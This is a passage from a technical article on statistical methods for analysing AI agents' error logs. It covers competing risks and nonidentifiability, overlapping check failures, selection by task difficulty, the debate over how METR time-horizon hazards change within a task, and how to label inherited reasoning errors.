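| 12.6% | 126 / 1,000 | What fraction of all runs will go wrong first through formatting? |
| 30% | 126 / 420 | How often does the model format badly when everything before was right? |
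| 30%, if the kinds are independent | 1 − Kaplan–Meier survival | What fraction of all runs would have a formatting error if no other error could occur? |

The 12.6% is the figure needed to staff a help desk for formatting complaints, while 126 out of 420 measures how good the model is at formatting. The last question concerns a situation that nobody has observed. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* reports that this figure is usually interpreted as a probability in an ideal world without the other events. Estimating it from first errors requires assuming that the 580 runs that failed earlier would have made formatting errors at the same rate as the other 420.

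### What first errors cannot show about independence

First errors alone cannot confirm that assumption, no matter how many are collected. Cox noted this problem in 1959 for two causes of failure, and Tsiatis proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975) that it arises with any number of causes.

To state the result, let Yⱼ be the point at which a run would make its first error of kind j if no other kind could occur. Each run has one such value for every kind, but the log contains only the smallest of them, T = min(Y₁, Y₂, …), and the kind C that it belongs to. The kinds are independent if

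P(Y₁ > t₁, Y₂ > t₂, …) = P(Y₁ > t₁) × P(Y₂ > t₂) × …

for all values of t₁, t₂ and so on. Tsiatis proved that for every joint distribution of the Yⱼ, however strongly they depend on each other, there is another one with independent values that produces exactly the same distribution of T and C. The two models can disagree about how common each kind of error would be on its own, but they predict the same log.

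The log in the first example contains 300 misreadings, 280 other errors, 126 formatting errors and 294 successes. If the kinds of error are independent, 30% of the 580 runs that failed earlier would also have had a formatting error, for a total of 300. But the total may be higher, because the long, untidy inputs that the model misreads may also be the ones whose results it can't format. The same log is consistent with any total from 126, if none of the 580 would have had a formatting error, to 706, if all of them would.

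These extremes are the bounds that Lindqvist credits to Peterson. The probability Gⱼ(t) that a kind would have occurred by time t on its own lies between its cumulative incidence and the cumulative incidence of all kinds together:

Fⱼ(t) ≤ Gⱼ(t) ≤ F(t)

The range for formatting errors is 12.6% to 70.6%, which is too wide to be very useful. Misreading has no such uncertainty because no other error can come before it.

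Tsiatis also works through a case where the mistake is easy to calculate. He takes two causes of death with

P(Y₁ > t₁, Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂)

where δ links the two causes. The true chance of escaping the first cause until age t, if it were the only one, is exp(−λt). An analyst who assumes independence will calculate exp(−λt − δt²/2) instead, even with perfect data. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, two of the values he uses, the true chance at t = 10 is 37%, and the analyst gets 14%.

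Tsiatis proved that some model with independent causes will reproduce the observed deaths from each cause, whether or not the causes are independent. He therefore warns researchers who assume independence not to be reassured by a good fit, as they often have been.

Dependence is likely when one kind of event is a reaction to the threat of another. Lindqvist's example is a maintenance crew that replaces a part because it looks worn. The replaced parts would have failed sooner than average, so the failure rate among the remaining parts is lower than it would have been for all the parts without replacements. An agent that gives up when it is stuck may have the same effect on an error log. Suppose it gives up at 3% of steps and issues a wrong command at 2%. If the rate of wrong commands would also be constant in an agent that never gave up, that rate could be anything from 2% to about 5%, by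 the reasoning in an example Lindqvist adapts from Bedford and Meilijson. Assuming independence gives 2%, the lowest value in that range.

An analyst therefore cannot use a first-error log as evidence for or against a common cause of two kinds of error. Nor can the log show how often a model that misread its input would have gone on to make a formatting error. The conditional rates and cumulative incidences are unaffected, because they describe what happened and don't assume that the kinds of error are independent.

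Other data can help. If the runs continued after their first error, an annotator can check the formatting in the 580 that went wrong earlier. If they stopped, an engineer can give the model a correct state just before the last stage and see how it formats the answer. Information about the tasks, such as input length, is a weaker substitute. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which such variables let an analyst recover the separate distributions. The conditions apply to particular families of models, so instead of justifying an assumption of independence, the analyst has to justify an assumption about how input length affects each kind of error.

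### When two errors fall at the same step

Tsiatis's proof treats time as continuous, so two errors never coincide. A run consists of discrete steps, and one step can contain several errors. Suppose 1,000 runs reach a database call. In 60 of them the agent gets only the table wrong, in 40 it gets only the dates wrong, in 30 it gets both wrong, and in 870 it gets both right.

| What the evaluator records | Wrong table | Wrong dates |
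|---|---|---|
| One error, checking the table first | 90 | 40 |
| One error, checking the dates first | 60 | 70 |
| Every error at the step | 90 | 70 |

If the evaluation program stops at the first check that fails, the order of its checks determines which error looks more common. Splitting a step into smaller ones solves this only if the agent did one thing before the other. The table and the dates are two properties of a single call, so neither came first.

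Recording both errors can also let analysts test whether they are independent. Alghamdi (2008) explains in *Discrete Lifetime Data* that this is sometimes possible when failure times are discrete and the data record every cause that occurred at the same time. Crowder proposed such a test in 1997. For two kinds of error, the idea is to sort the runs at each step into a two-by-two table by whether each error occurred. In the database example, 9% of the runs have the wrong table and 7% have the wrong dates, so if the two errors were independent, about 6 in 1,000 runs would have both. The actual number is 30 in 1,000, so the errors are clearly related.

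If the test result is consistent with independence, some independent model fits the data, but a dependent one might fit equally well. The test also can't be applied to kinds of error that never share a step, such as misreading and formatting in the first example.

The order of checking can also differ from the order of events over a whole run. Many grading programs have to parse an answer before they can judge its content, so they check the formatting first even though the model formats the answer last. Suppose the 1,000 runs in the first example all continue to the end, the kinds of error are independent, and a program checks for formatting errors, then misreading, then everything else. It will label 300 runs as formatting errors, 210 as misreadings and 196 as other errors. The number of failed runs is still 706, but formatting has gone from the rarest label to the most common. A report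 that gives one label per run should therefore state whether the label is the earliest error in the run or the first one the program found.

### Every failed check, or one divided failure

*RGDT-BENCH* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on overlapping failures. It tests whether models can apply written rules to a case and justify the decision, using policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transaction rules. In one example, a response rejects a claim because of a missed deadline, overlooking a valid waiver of that deadline. The claim wasn't covered anyway, so the decision is right but the stated reason is wrong.

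Six models wrote 86,784 responses. A language model extracted the claims in each response, and a program compared them with a reference. The program applied four checks to the reasoning:

- *Rule use*: each judgment rests on the rule that governs it.
- *Condition*: the response judges every condition that matters, and judges it correctly.
- *Evidence*: the facts of the case support each judgment.
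- *Aggregation*: the response combines all the required judgments in the way the rules prescribe.

Zhao and colleagues then found that 35.9% of responses with a correct decision but incomplete reasoning failed at least two of the four checks. Of the 391 responses that left out a required condition, 385 also failed another check, as did 1,088 of the 1,237 that judged a condition incorrectly. They conclude that an evaluation should report every failed requirement instead of assigning a single cause based on the order of the checks.

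Their advice is sound, although the overlap of 385 out of 391 is probably due largely to how the checks are defined. The aggregation check requires the response to include every necessary condition in its final decision, so a response that never mentions one will usually fail that check too. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the model has two separate weaknesses.

Two measures summarise the failures. *Involvement* is the percentage of responses that fail a given check, whatever else they fail. The *attribution share* divides each response equally among the checks it fails, so a response that fails both rule use and evidence adds half a unit to each.

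| Check | Involvement | Responses that fail only this check | Attribution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule use | 44.5% | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Condition | 32.3% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Evidence | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.2% |
| Aggregation | 41.6% | 9.5% | 23.2% |

The first two columns also show how much the order of checking could change the counts. A program that stopped at the first failed check would attribute 32.3% of the responses to the condition check if it ran that check first, but only 2.8% if it ran it last, because only responses that passed all the other checks would be left. For the aggregation check, the figures would be 41.6% and 9.5%.

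Involvement is the better measure of how common a fault is, because it does not depend on what other faults a response has. Involvement figures add up to 152% here, which can confuse readers who expect a total of 100%. Attribution shares do add up to 100%, but like first-error shares, they depend on the other kinds of error. If the models stopped making evidence errors, the attribution share for rule use would rise even if they made as many rule-use errors as before. The condition check has a low share mainly because its failures rarely occur alone.

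The two measures rank the checks differently. Aggregation ranks well above evidence by involvement but slightly below it by attribution share. The second gap is too small to rely on, since it reverses when Zhao and colleagues weight the four tasks equally. The labels are also imperfect. Human reviewers who examined 360 responses agreed with the program 84.2% of the time on whether the reasoning was complete.

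### First messages and all messages from a compiler

Researchers in programming education have compared first-error counts with full counts on a much larger scale. When a student's program contains a mistake, the compiler may print several error messages. Some can be side effects, since a missing bracket may make the compiler misinterpret the lines that follow. Programmers therefore often fix the first error, ignore the rest and compile again.

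Becker, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Fix the First, Ignore the Rest*, applied this habit to the analysis of error messages. They took more than 21 million messages from Blackbox, a large dataset of beginners' programming activity, and ranked the types of message by frequency, once counting every message and once counting only the first from each attempt to compile. The ranking based on all messages was broadly consistent with other researchers' published lists. Counting only first messages changed both the ranks and the frequencies. Becker and colleagues suggest that this could matter for teaching and for the design of programming tools.

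With so many messages, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison doesn't establish which ranking is closer to the mistakes students make. Counting every message inflates the kinds of mistake that trigger further error messages. Counting only the first leaves out independent mistakes later in the program and favours the kinds the compiler checks for first. Java compilers, for example, generally check syntax before types, so a type error may stay hidden until the student has fixed the syntax.

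Neither count is adjusted for how often each kind of error could have occurred, so a message about loops may be rare because students write loops well or because they write few of them. Compiler data have one advantage over a log of AI runs. A student who repairs the first mistake compiles again, and a mistake missed in the first count can then appear as the first message. An agent that fails a task usually gets no second attempt, so its later errors never enter a first-error count. But a student who compiles five times without fixing a mistake may add five messages to the count, so the totals partly reflect how hard a mistake is to repair.

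### Underlying and multiple causes of death

Mortality statistics involve the same choice, because official tables usually assign each death to one *underlying cause*, the condition that started the chain of events leading to death, although a death certificate can list several others. Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, compared three ways of counting. Australian deaths in 2017 involved 3.4 causes on average. Between 2015 and 2017, high blood pressure was the underlying cause of only 2.2 deaths per 100,000 people a year, but it appeared on death certificates about 35 times as often, making it the fourth most frequently mentioned cause. If every mention is counted, though, the causes add up to more than the number of deaths. Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related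 mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, avoided this with French data by weighting the causes of each death so that the weights add up to one, much like the attribution shares of Zhao and colleagues. In their main weighted analysis, Bishop and colleagues gave half of each death to the underlying cause and divided the other half equally among the contributing causes. High blood pressure then ranked tenth, and kidney failure rose from 17th to eighth. The half is a convention, and a different weight would give different rates. Coronary heart disease, dementia and stroke were the three leading causes under all three methods.

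## Allowing for differences between the runs that survive

Dividing the errors at a step by the number of runs that reached it corrects for having fewer runs at later steps, but not for differences between the runs that remain and those that have dropped out. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that reach late steps are mostly on easier tasks. A model can therefore appear to become more reliable as it works, even if no step is easier than the one before.

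In an invented test, a model attempts 500 tasks with an error rate of 5% at every step and 500 with a rate of 40%. The evaluator doesn't know which are which.

| Step | Runs on easy tasks | Runs on hard tasks | Hard tasks as a share of runs | Pooled conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 475 | 300 | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 451 | 180 | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 429 | 108 | 20.1% | 12.0% |

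The denominators are correct, and the pooled rate still falls by almost half although no task gets easier. If πₖ is the hard tasks' share of the runs that reach step k, then

pooled hₖ = πₖ × 40% + (1 − πₖ) × 5%

The hard tasks lose 40% of their remaining runs at every step and the easy tasks lose 5%, so πₖ shrinks and the pooled rate moves towards 5%.

Demographers worked this out for human populations. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, allowed for differences in people's *frailty*, their underlying susceptibility to death, and found that life tables which ignore these differences underestimate how fast individuals age. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. Individuals could be reforming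 over time, but the same decline would appear without any individual changing if some had reformed from the start and the others never would. In an accompanying numerical example, 80% of a group have a constant risk of 6% per period and the rest have a constant risk of 1%. The pooled risk starts at 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 75 periods.

Selection can also hide a real rise in the error rate. If the error rate in every task of the invented test rose by a tenth at each step (from 40% to 44%, for example), the pooled rate would still fall from 22.5% to 20.4%, then 17.6%, then 14.6%.

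Randomised comparisons have the same problem after the first step. Suppose an engineer assigns runs at random to the old prompt or to a new one that lowers the error rate on hard tasks from 40% to 30% at every step. The pooled rate at step 1 is 17.5% with the new prompt and 22.5% with the old one. At step 4 it is 12.1% with the new prompt and 12.0% with the old one, because more runs on hard tasks survive with the new prompt. The engineer might wrongly conclude that the new prompt stops helping at later steps. Vaupel and Yashin warn of this mistake in medical trials, where a treatment that helps only frail patients will seem to wear off.

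The pooled rate is still a good forecast. If the evaluator knows only that a run has reached step 4, the run has a 12.0% chance of going wrong there. But this rate is not evidence that step 4 is easier than step 1.

### The dispute over AI agents' time horizons

The same question has divided analysts of the best-known data on how long AI agents can work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has agents attempt software tasks and times human engineers on the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes half of the time. The data show whether each run succeeded, but not where a failed run went wrong. Several analysts have nevertheless used them to estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task. They treat the success rate on two-hour tasks as the fraction of runs that survive two hours of work.

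Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on tasks of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks will complete 25% of two-hour tasks. This would happen if a task consisted of many small subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

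Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape: the hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. When κ is 0.6, the hazard after two hours is about three-quarters of the hazard after one. Hamilton took these values as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and that humans do so even better. But the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's own curve, and each was preferred for seven models. Hamilton also warned that a task's length and its difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

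In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard because the shape κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The models all attempted tasks from the same suite, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If some of those tasks are harder than others of the same length, the mixture will lower every model's κ. The human curve also combines people of different ability, which may be why its κ is the lowest of all. Ord had pointed out both effects in 2025.

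According to Ord, the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's. The reason for the curve's shape also affects how closely an agent needs to be supervised. If the hazard really falls within a task, a supervisor can relax once an agent has worked for an hour without failing. If tasks differ only in difficulty, an hour without failure suggests that the task is easy, and the supervisor should not expect the hazard to fall during a task already known to be hard.

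Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a single success curve cannot settle the matter. In Zhao's model, the chance that an agent completes task i, which takes a human t minutes, is

pᵢ = exp(−Zᵢ × (t/s)^k)

where Zᵢ is the task's frailty, or how hard it is for its length, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The observed curve is the average over all tasks of that length. Zhao showed that an observed Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k that is at least κ, and from no smaller one. Differences between tasks can make the pooled hazard fall faster than the hazard within each task, but never more slowly. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore rules out values of k below 0.6 and leaves open whether the hazard within a task falls, stays constant or rises. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but differed widely in difficulty, the fitted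 shape was 0.532, which is lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

The result also applies to the curve that METR uses, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where k must be at least β. If β is above 1, k must be too, so only a rising hazard fits. A rising hazard is still possible when β is 1 or less. β is above 1 exactly when an agent's 80% horizon is more than a quarter of its 50% horizon.

### What a second run of the same task adds

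Running each task twice provides the missing information. In the invented test, where error rates are constant within each task, a single run completes 63.1% of two-step tasks and 47.2% of four-step tasks. If the model attempts every two-step task twice, both runs succeed on 47.2% of the tasks. This matches the four-step figure because, with a constant error rate, getting two steps right in each of two runs is exactly as likely as getting four steps right in one run. That holds for every task, so it also holds for the average, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks.

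In the version of the test where every task's error rate rises by a tenth at each step, both runs succeed on 45.9% of two-step tasks, but a single run completes only 43.4% of four-step tasks, because the third and fourth steps are harder than a second attempt at the first two. The pairs of runs can distinguish this version from the other, which the pooled error rate can't do because it falls in both.

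Zhao turns this into a general method. He takes the rate at which two runs both succeed on tasks of some length, then finds the longer length at which one run succeeds equally often. If the hazard is constant within a task, the longer length is twice the shorter one. In general the ratio is 2^(1/k), so it is below 2 for a rising hazard and above 2 for a falling one. The figures below are for tasks at an agent's 50% horizon, calculated from Zhao's formulas for β = 0.8.

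| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 2.0 |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 |

All three kinds of agent have the same success curve. If two runs of a task usually end the same way, tasks of the same length must differ a lot in difficulty. Those differences alone could make the success curve flatter than the observed one, in which case the hazard within each task must rise for the curve to match.

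When one agent repeats a task in METR's data, its runs agree with each other unusually often. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of these sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures. If human time determined the chance of success and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous.

### What METR's runs show about the hazard

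Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases, TH1.0 and TH1.1. For TH1.1, METR revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that would take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests of the method.

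In Zhao's main analyses, no model's 95% interval was entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a fall, not as evidence against one. The evidence for a rising hazard comes from the models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and it differs between the releases. The table shows how many of these models have an interval entirely on the side of a rising hazard.

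| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

GPT-5 in TH1.0 is a clear case. Zhao's estimate from runs in different batches implies that two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks about as often as one run succeeds on 74-minute tasks. If the hazard were constant, the single run's tasks would be two hours long. For GPT-5 and o3 in that release, the estimated β is also above 1, so the ordinary success curve already points to a rising hazard. However, the five models attempted largely the same tasks, so their results are not independent confirmations, and the same was true of Hamilton's many shapes below 1.

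The result for TH1.1 depends on how METR obtained the human times. Leaving out the tasks with estimated times removes 26 of the 31 longest tasks, which the strongest agents are most likely to fail. That widens the intervals but doesn't fully explain the dependence. The median estimate of 1/k, which would be 1 for a constant hazard, is 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times, though the last figure covers only 13 of the 20 models. The rise therefore looks weaker within each group than in the combined data. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks, or errors in the human times, may be responsible, but could not establish either. METR (2026) noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as agents solved more of the suite, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to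 20%.

Zhao's conclusions rest on several assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent, given how hard the task is. Runs launched together may share a faulty server, for example, and so fail together. The agreement would then look like a difference between tasks and suggest a rising hazard. This is why Zhao also used only pairs from different batches, separated by a gap of at least an hour. A direct test found no excess agreement within batches on average, but if the true excess correlation were 0.1, the test would detect it at most 13% of the time.
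- Long tasks are not harder or easier for their length than short ones. In the model, Zᵢ has the same distribution at every length.
- The success curve has the shape that METR assumes. The conclusion about direction does not need the Weibull form within a task, but it does need this one.
- The number of runs per task is unrelated to difficulty in any way that distorts the comparison. In one of Zhao's examples the hazard is constant, but tasks are more likely to enter the analysis the harder and longer they are, and the estimate of 1/k comes out at 1.14 instead of 1. With the opposite selection it comes out at 1.73.
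- A task that takes a human two hours starts with the same risks as a one-hour task and then continues for another hour. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so the data contain no test of this.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Without it, k above 1 means only that the likelihood of failure grows faster than human time, perhaps because four-hour tasks pose a different kind of problem from one-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI agents hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Human minutes are therefore an uneven measure of an agent's opportunity to fail, which distorts any hazard calculated per human minute.

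A direct answer requires giving agents the same task at several lengths. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) comes close to this. It describes tests in which models received the plan and all the necessary knowledge and only had to carry out the steps. They still became less accurate on longer tasks, and they made more mistakes after earlier mistakes of their own. The effect of earlier mistakes could raise the risk of failure in METR's data, where an agent can make an error and carry on. But it can't raise a conditional first-error rate, because every run in the denominator is free of errors up to that point.

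For now, METR's data do not support the claim that agents become more reliable as a task goes on. They give some support, mainly in the older release, to the claim that agents become less reliable. A time-horizon curve is not a sound basis for inferring how an agent's reliability changes within a task.

### Keeping the mix of tasks the same at every step

To compare two steps fairly, an analyst needs each step's error rate on the same mix of tasks. In the invented test, that rate is 22.5% at every step, the average of 5% and 40%. The analyst can estimate it in several ways.

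The most direct method is to run every task many times, calculate the error rates separately for each task, and then average them with the same weights at every step. This assumes that runs of the same task have the same chance of an error at a step, whether or not they failed earlier. It also requires many runs, since only 21.6% of runs on the hard tasks reach step 4. With ten runs per task, about 9% of the hard tasks would have no run that got that far. If the analyst leaves those tasks out at step 4, and some hard tasks are worse than others, the average will again be biased toward easier tasks.

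Two runs per task are enough to show whether tasks differ in difficulty. At step 1 of the invented test, 22.5% of runs go wrong. If all tasks were equally hard, two runs of a task would both go wrong there 5.1% of the time, but they both go wrong 8.1% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends a similar check on whole runs, comparing the rate at which k runs all succeed with the single-run success rate raised to the power k. A large gap means that the runs are not independent trials with one common success rate.

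Predictions can be far off if they assume that a model has the same chance of success on every task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of its runs. If that were its chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times out of 20 on about two tasks in 100,000. Its estimated rate of 20 successes out of 20 is 46.89%. The difference between tasks this model almost always completes and tasks it often fails affects its results far more than chance does, and a pooled error rate for late steps would mostly describe the tasks it almost always completes.

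Many evaluations can't make this check because it requires repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that researchers too often report a success rate from a single run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes treating variation between runs of the same task separately from differences between tasks, which also requires repeated runs. Zhao's results suggest that evaluators who plan repeated runs should fix the number per task in advance, instead of rerunning the interesting tasks, and spread the runs over separate batches.

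If repeated runs are too expensive, an analyst can group tasks by a measure of difficulty known beforehand, such as input length, and calculate error rates within each group. This method, called *stratification*, assumes that tasks within a group are about equally hard. If they aren't, the error rates within the group will still fall from step to step because the harder tasks tend to fail first, leaving the easier ones.

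Stratifying by one characteristic can also change the mix of another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measures how often an error in a model's reasoning carries through to the answer. The rate is 33.5% for early errors, 27.4% for middle errors and 22.5% for late errors. An early error has more steps after it to affect, so the analysis also compares only cases with three or four steps remaining. The rates are then 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so late errors carry through most often. But a late error with so few steps remaining must come from a short chain of reasoning, and many of the short chains come from BBH, a set of especially hard problems. In that group, late errors carry through in 38.1% of cases on BBH and 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The experiment produced too little data to separate the effects of position, remaining steps and difficulty.

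Analysts should not discard tasks because of their results, even tasks that every model solves or that no model solves. Those tasks are little help in comparing models, but dropping them in Zhao's simulations raised the estimate of 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, which makes a rising hazard harder to find.

A *frailty model* allows for differences that nobody has measured. In the regression that Bogdanov and colleagues fitted to their marshmallow runs, an analyst could add a term uᵢ for each task:

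log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ + uᵢ

We don't know the uᵢ, so we assume they follow a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimate how widely they vary. The baselines αₜ then describe how the error rate changes from step to step for a task of given difficulty. Bogdanov and colleagues had only one task, so their version would need a term for each agent. Without that term, some of the drop in their pooled hazard after the first step may be due to the most impatient agents leaving first.

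*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the classic form of the model, in which a hidden difficulty multiplies the cumulative hazard of every agent that attempts the task. The results of different agents are independent once the difficulty is fixed. Both versions assume that a task that is hard at one step is hard to the same degree at all the others. That would be wrong for a task with a barely legible table and a simple calculation. With only one run per task, the problem Zhao identified also arises: a wide spread of uᵢ and a falling baseline can produce the same data, so which one the model infers depends on the assumed distribution. Repeated runs make the estimate depend much less on that distribution.

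Allowing for hidden difficulty can also improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model that gives each of METR's tasks its own difficulty and lets repeated runs of an agent on a task resemble each other. On tasks left out of the fitting, it predicted success better on all 12 of their measures than the version of METR's method they used for comparison. A simpler model that only let difficulty depend more flexibly on human time also did better, so the improvement is not all due to the hidden difficulties.

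The remaining method, *inverse probability weighting*, gives more weight to runs that were unlikely to get as far as they did. The analyst estimates each run's chance of reaching the step from its task's characteristics, then weights the run by one divided by that chance. In the invented test, runs on hard tasks have a 0.216 probability of reaching step 4, so each of the 108 that reach it counts as 4.6 runs. Each of the 429 runs on easy tasks that reach it counts as 1.2. The weighted totals are again 500 runs on hard tasks and 500 on easy ones, and the weighted error rate is 22.5%.

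Weighting gives the same result as stratification when there are only two groups, and it is more convenient when there are many characteristics to allow for. It works only if the analyst has measured everything that affects both the chance of reaching the step and the chance of an error there. An evaluator who can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones can't calculate these weights. Every kind of task must also have some chance of reaching the step, because otherwise there are no runs of that kind to weight. Weighting also reduces precision, so the 537 weighted runs at step 4 contain about as much information as 345 unweighted ones.

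### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing runs

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still put limits on a step's error rate, by the same reasoning as for the formatting errors earlier. For Report in the sales task, with 168 errors in 420 attempts, the rate if all 1,000 runs had reached the step would lie between 168/1,000 and 748/1,000. In general, with N runs in total, nₖ that reach step k and dₖ that go wrong there, the limits are

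dₖ / N and (dₖ + N − nₖ) / N

| Step | Conditional error rate | Lowest rate if all runs had reached it | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Plan | 20% | 14% | 44% |
| Calculate | 25% | 14% | 58% |
| Report | 40% | 16.8% | 74.8% |

The gap between the limits equals the fraction of runs that never reached the step. More runs of the same kind would reduce the sampling error in each limit, which is two or three percentage points for Report, but would not narrow the gap.

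Report appears to be a weaker step than Read, with a conditional error rate of 40% against 30%. This conclusion depends on an assumption about the missing runs, because the bounds also allow a rate of 16.8% for Report. It is enough to assume that the runs that failed earlier would have got Report wrong at least as often as the runs that reached it. The rate for all runs is then between 40% and 74.8%, which makes Report the weaker step. This assumption is plausible if tasks that are hard at one step are also hard at the others. It would be wrong if, say, the tables that are hardest to read were the easiest to report on. An engineer who suspects this can check by starting the model at Report with correct figures from those tables.

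## Marking errors after the first one

When a run goes wrong before a step such as Report, the model often continues to the end, so the trace also contains the later steps. Before labelling them, an annotator has to decide what counts as an error in a step that starts from a wrong number.

### Two standards of correctness

Suppose a school wants three pencils for every pupil in 8 classes of 25. Pencils come in boxes of 50 at 4 euros a box, and a courier charges 2 euros per kilometre for 9 kilometres. The school needs 600 pencils, or 12 boxes, so the correct total is 48 + 18 = 66 euros, but a model gets 72.

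| Step | What the model writes | True for the original problem? | Valid given what came before? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 25 = 220 pupils | No | No | New error |
| 2 | 220 × 3 = 660 pencils | No | Yes | Inherited error |
| 3 | 660 ÷ 50 = 13.2, so 14 boxes | No | Yes | Inherited error |
| 4 | 9 × 2 = 18 euros for delivery | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 5 | 14 × 4 = 54 euros for pencils | No | No | New error |
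| 6 | 54 + 18 = 72 euros in total | No | Yes | Inherited error |

Under the *truth* standard, graders compare each step with a correct solution of the original problem. Under the *validity* standard, they check whether the step follows from the problem and from the earlier steps it uses, even if those steps are wrong. An *inherited error* is a step that is valid but false because an earlier step it uses is wrong.

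This run has five errors by the truth standard, two by the validity standard, and one in a first-error record. An engineer measuring how well the model multiplies needs the validity standard. The model multiplied four times and got two of the products wrong. The count is three by the truth standard because it includes a correct multiplication of a wrong number.

The truth standard is still needed to tell whether a run has recovered. The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. If the model had written 14 × 4 = 48 at step 5, the step would be true but invalid, and the final answer would be 66. An annotator who checked only for truth would see a recovery and miss the second multiplication error.

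*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses both ideas. Its models keep a running total of numbers. *Step accuracy* counts an addition as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even to a wrong total. *Task accuracy* counts only runs with no mistake so far.

An inherited error also appears in a trace in *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). The model has to sort a list by swapping neighbours and write out the list after each swap. It swaps the second and third items of 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 but writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead of 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. It then correctly swaps the third and fourth items of the list it wrote. The result is valid but false, and Guo and colleagues label it "propagated".

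### Linking each step to its premises

To judge whether a step is valid, an annotator has to know which earlier steps it relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) records this for every step. A step's *premises* are the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. In the pencil example, the premises of step 6 are steps 4 and 5. Step 4 has no premises because its numbers come straight from the problem.

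Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish *native errors*, which are mistakes in the step itself, from *accumulation errors*, which are steps that are valid in isolation but have at least one wrong premise. An accumulation error is what the table above calls an inherited error. Their method finds both in three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. It checks the step's arithmetic, and separately checks whether the step is consistent with its premises.
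3. A program follows the links and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed both checks but has a premise already marked wrong.

In the pencil example, the program would propagate the error from step 1 to steps 2 and 3 but not to step 4. A rule that marks every step after the first error as incorrect would mislabel step 4.

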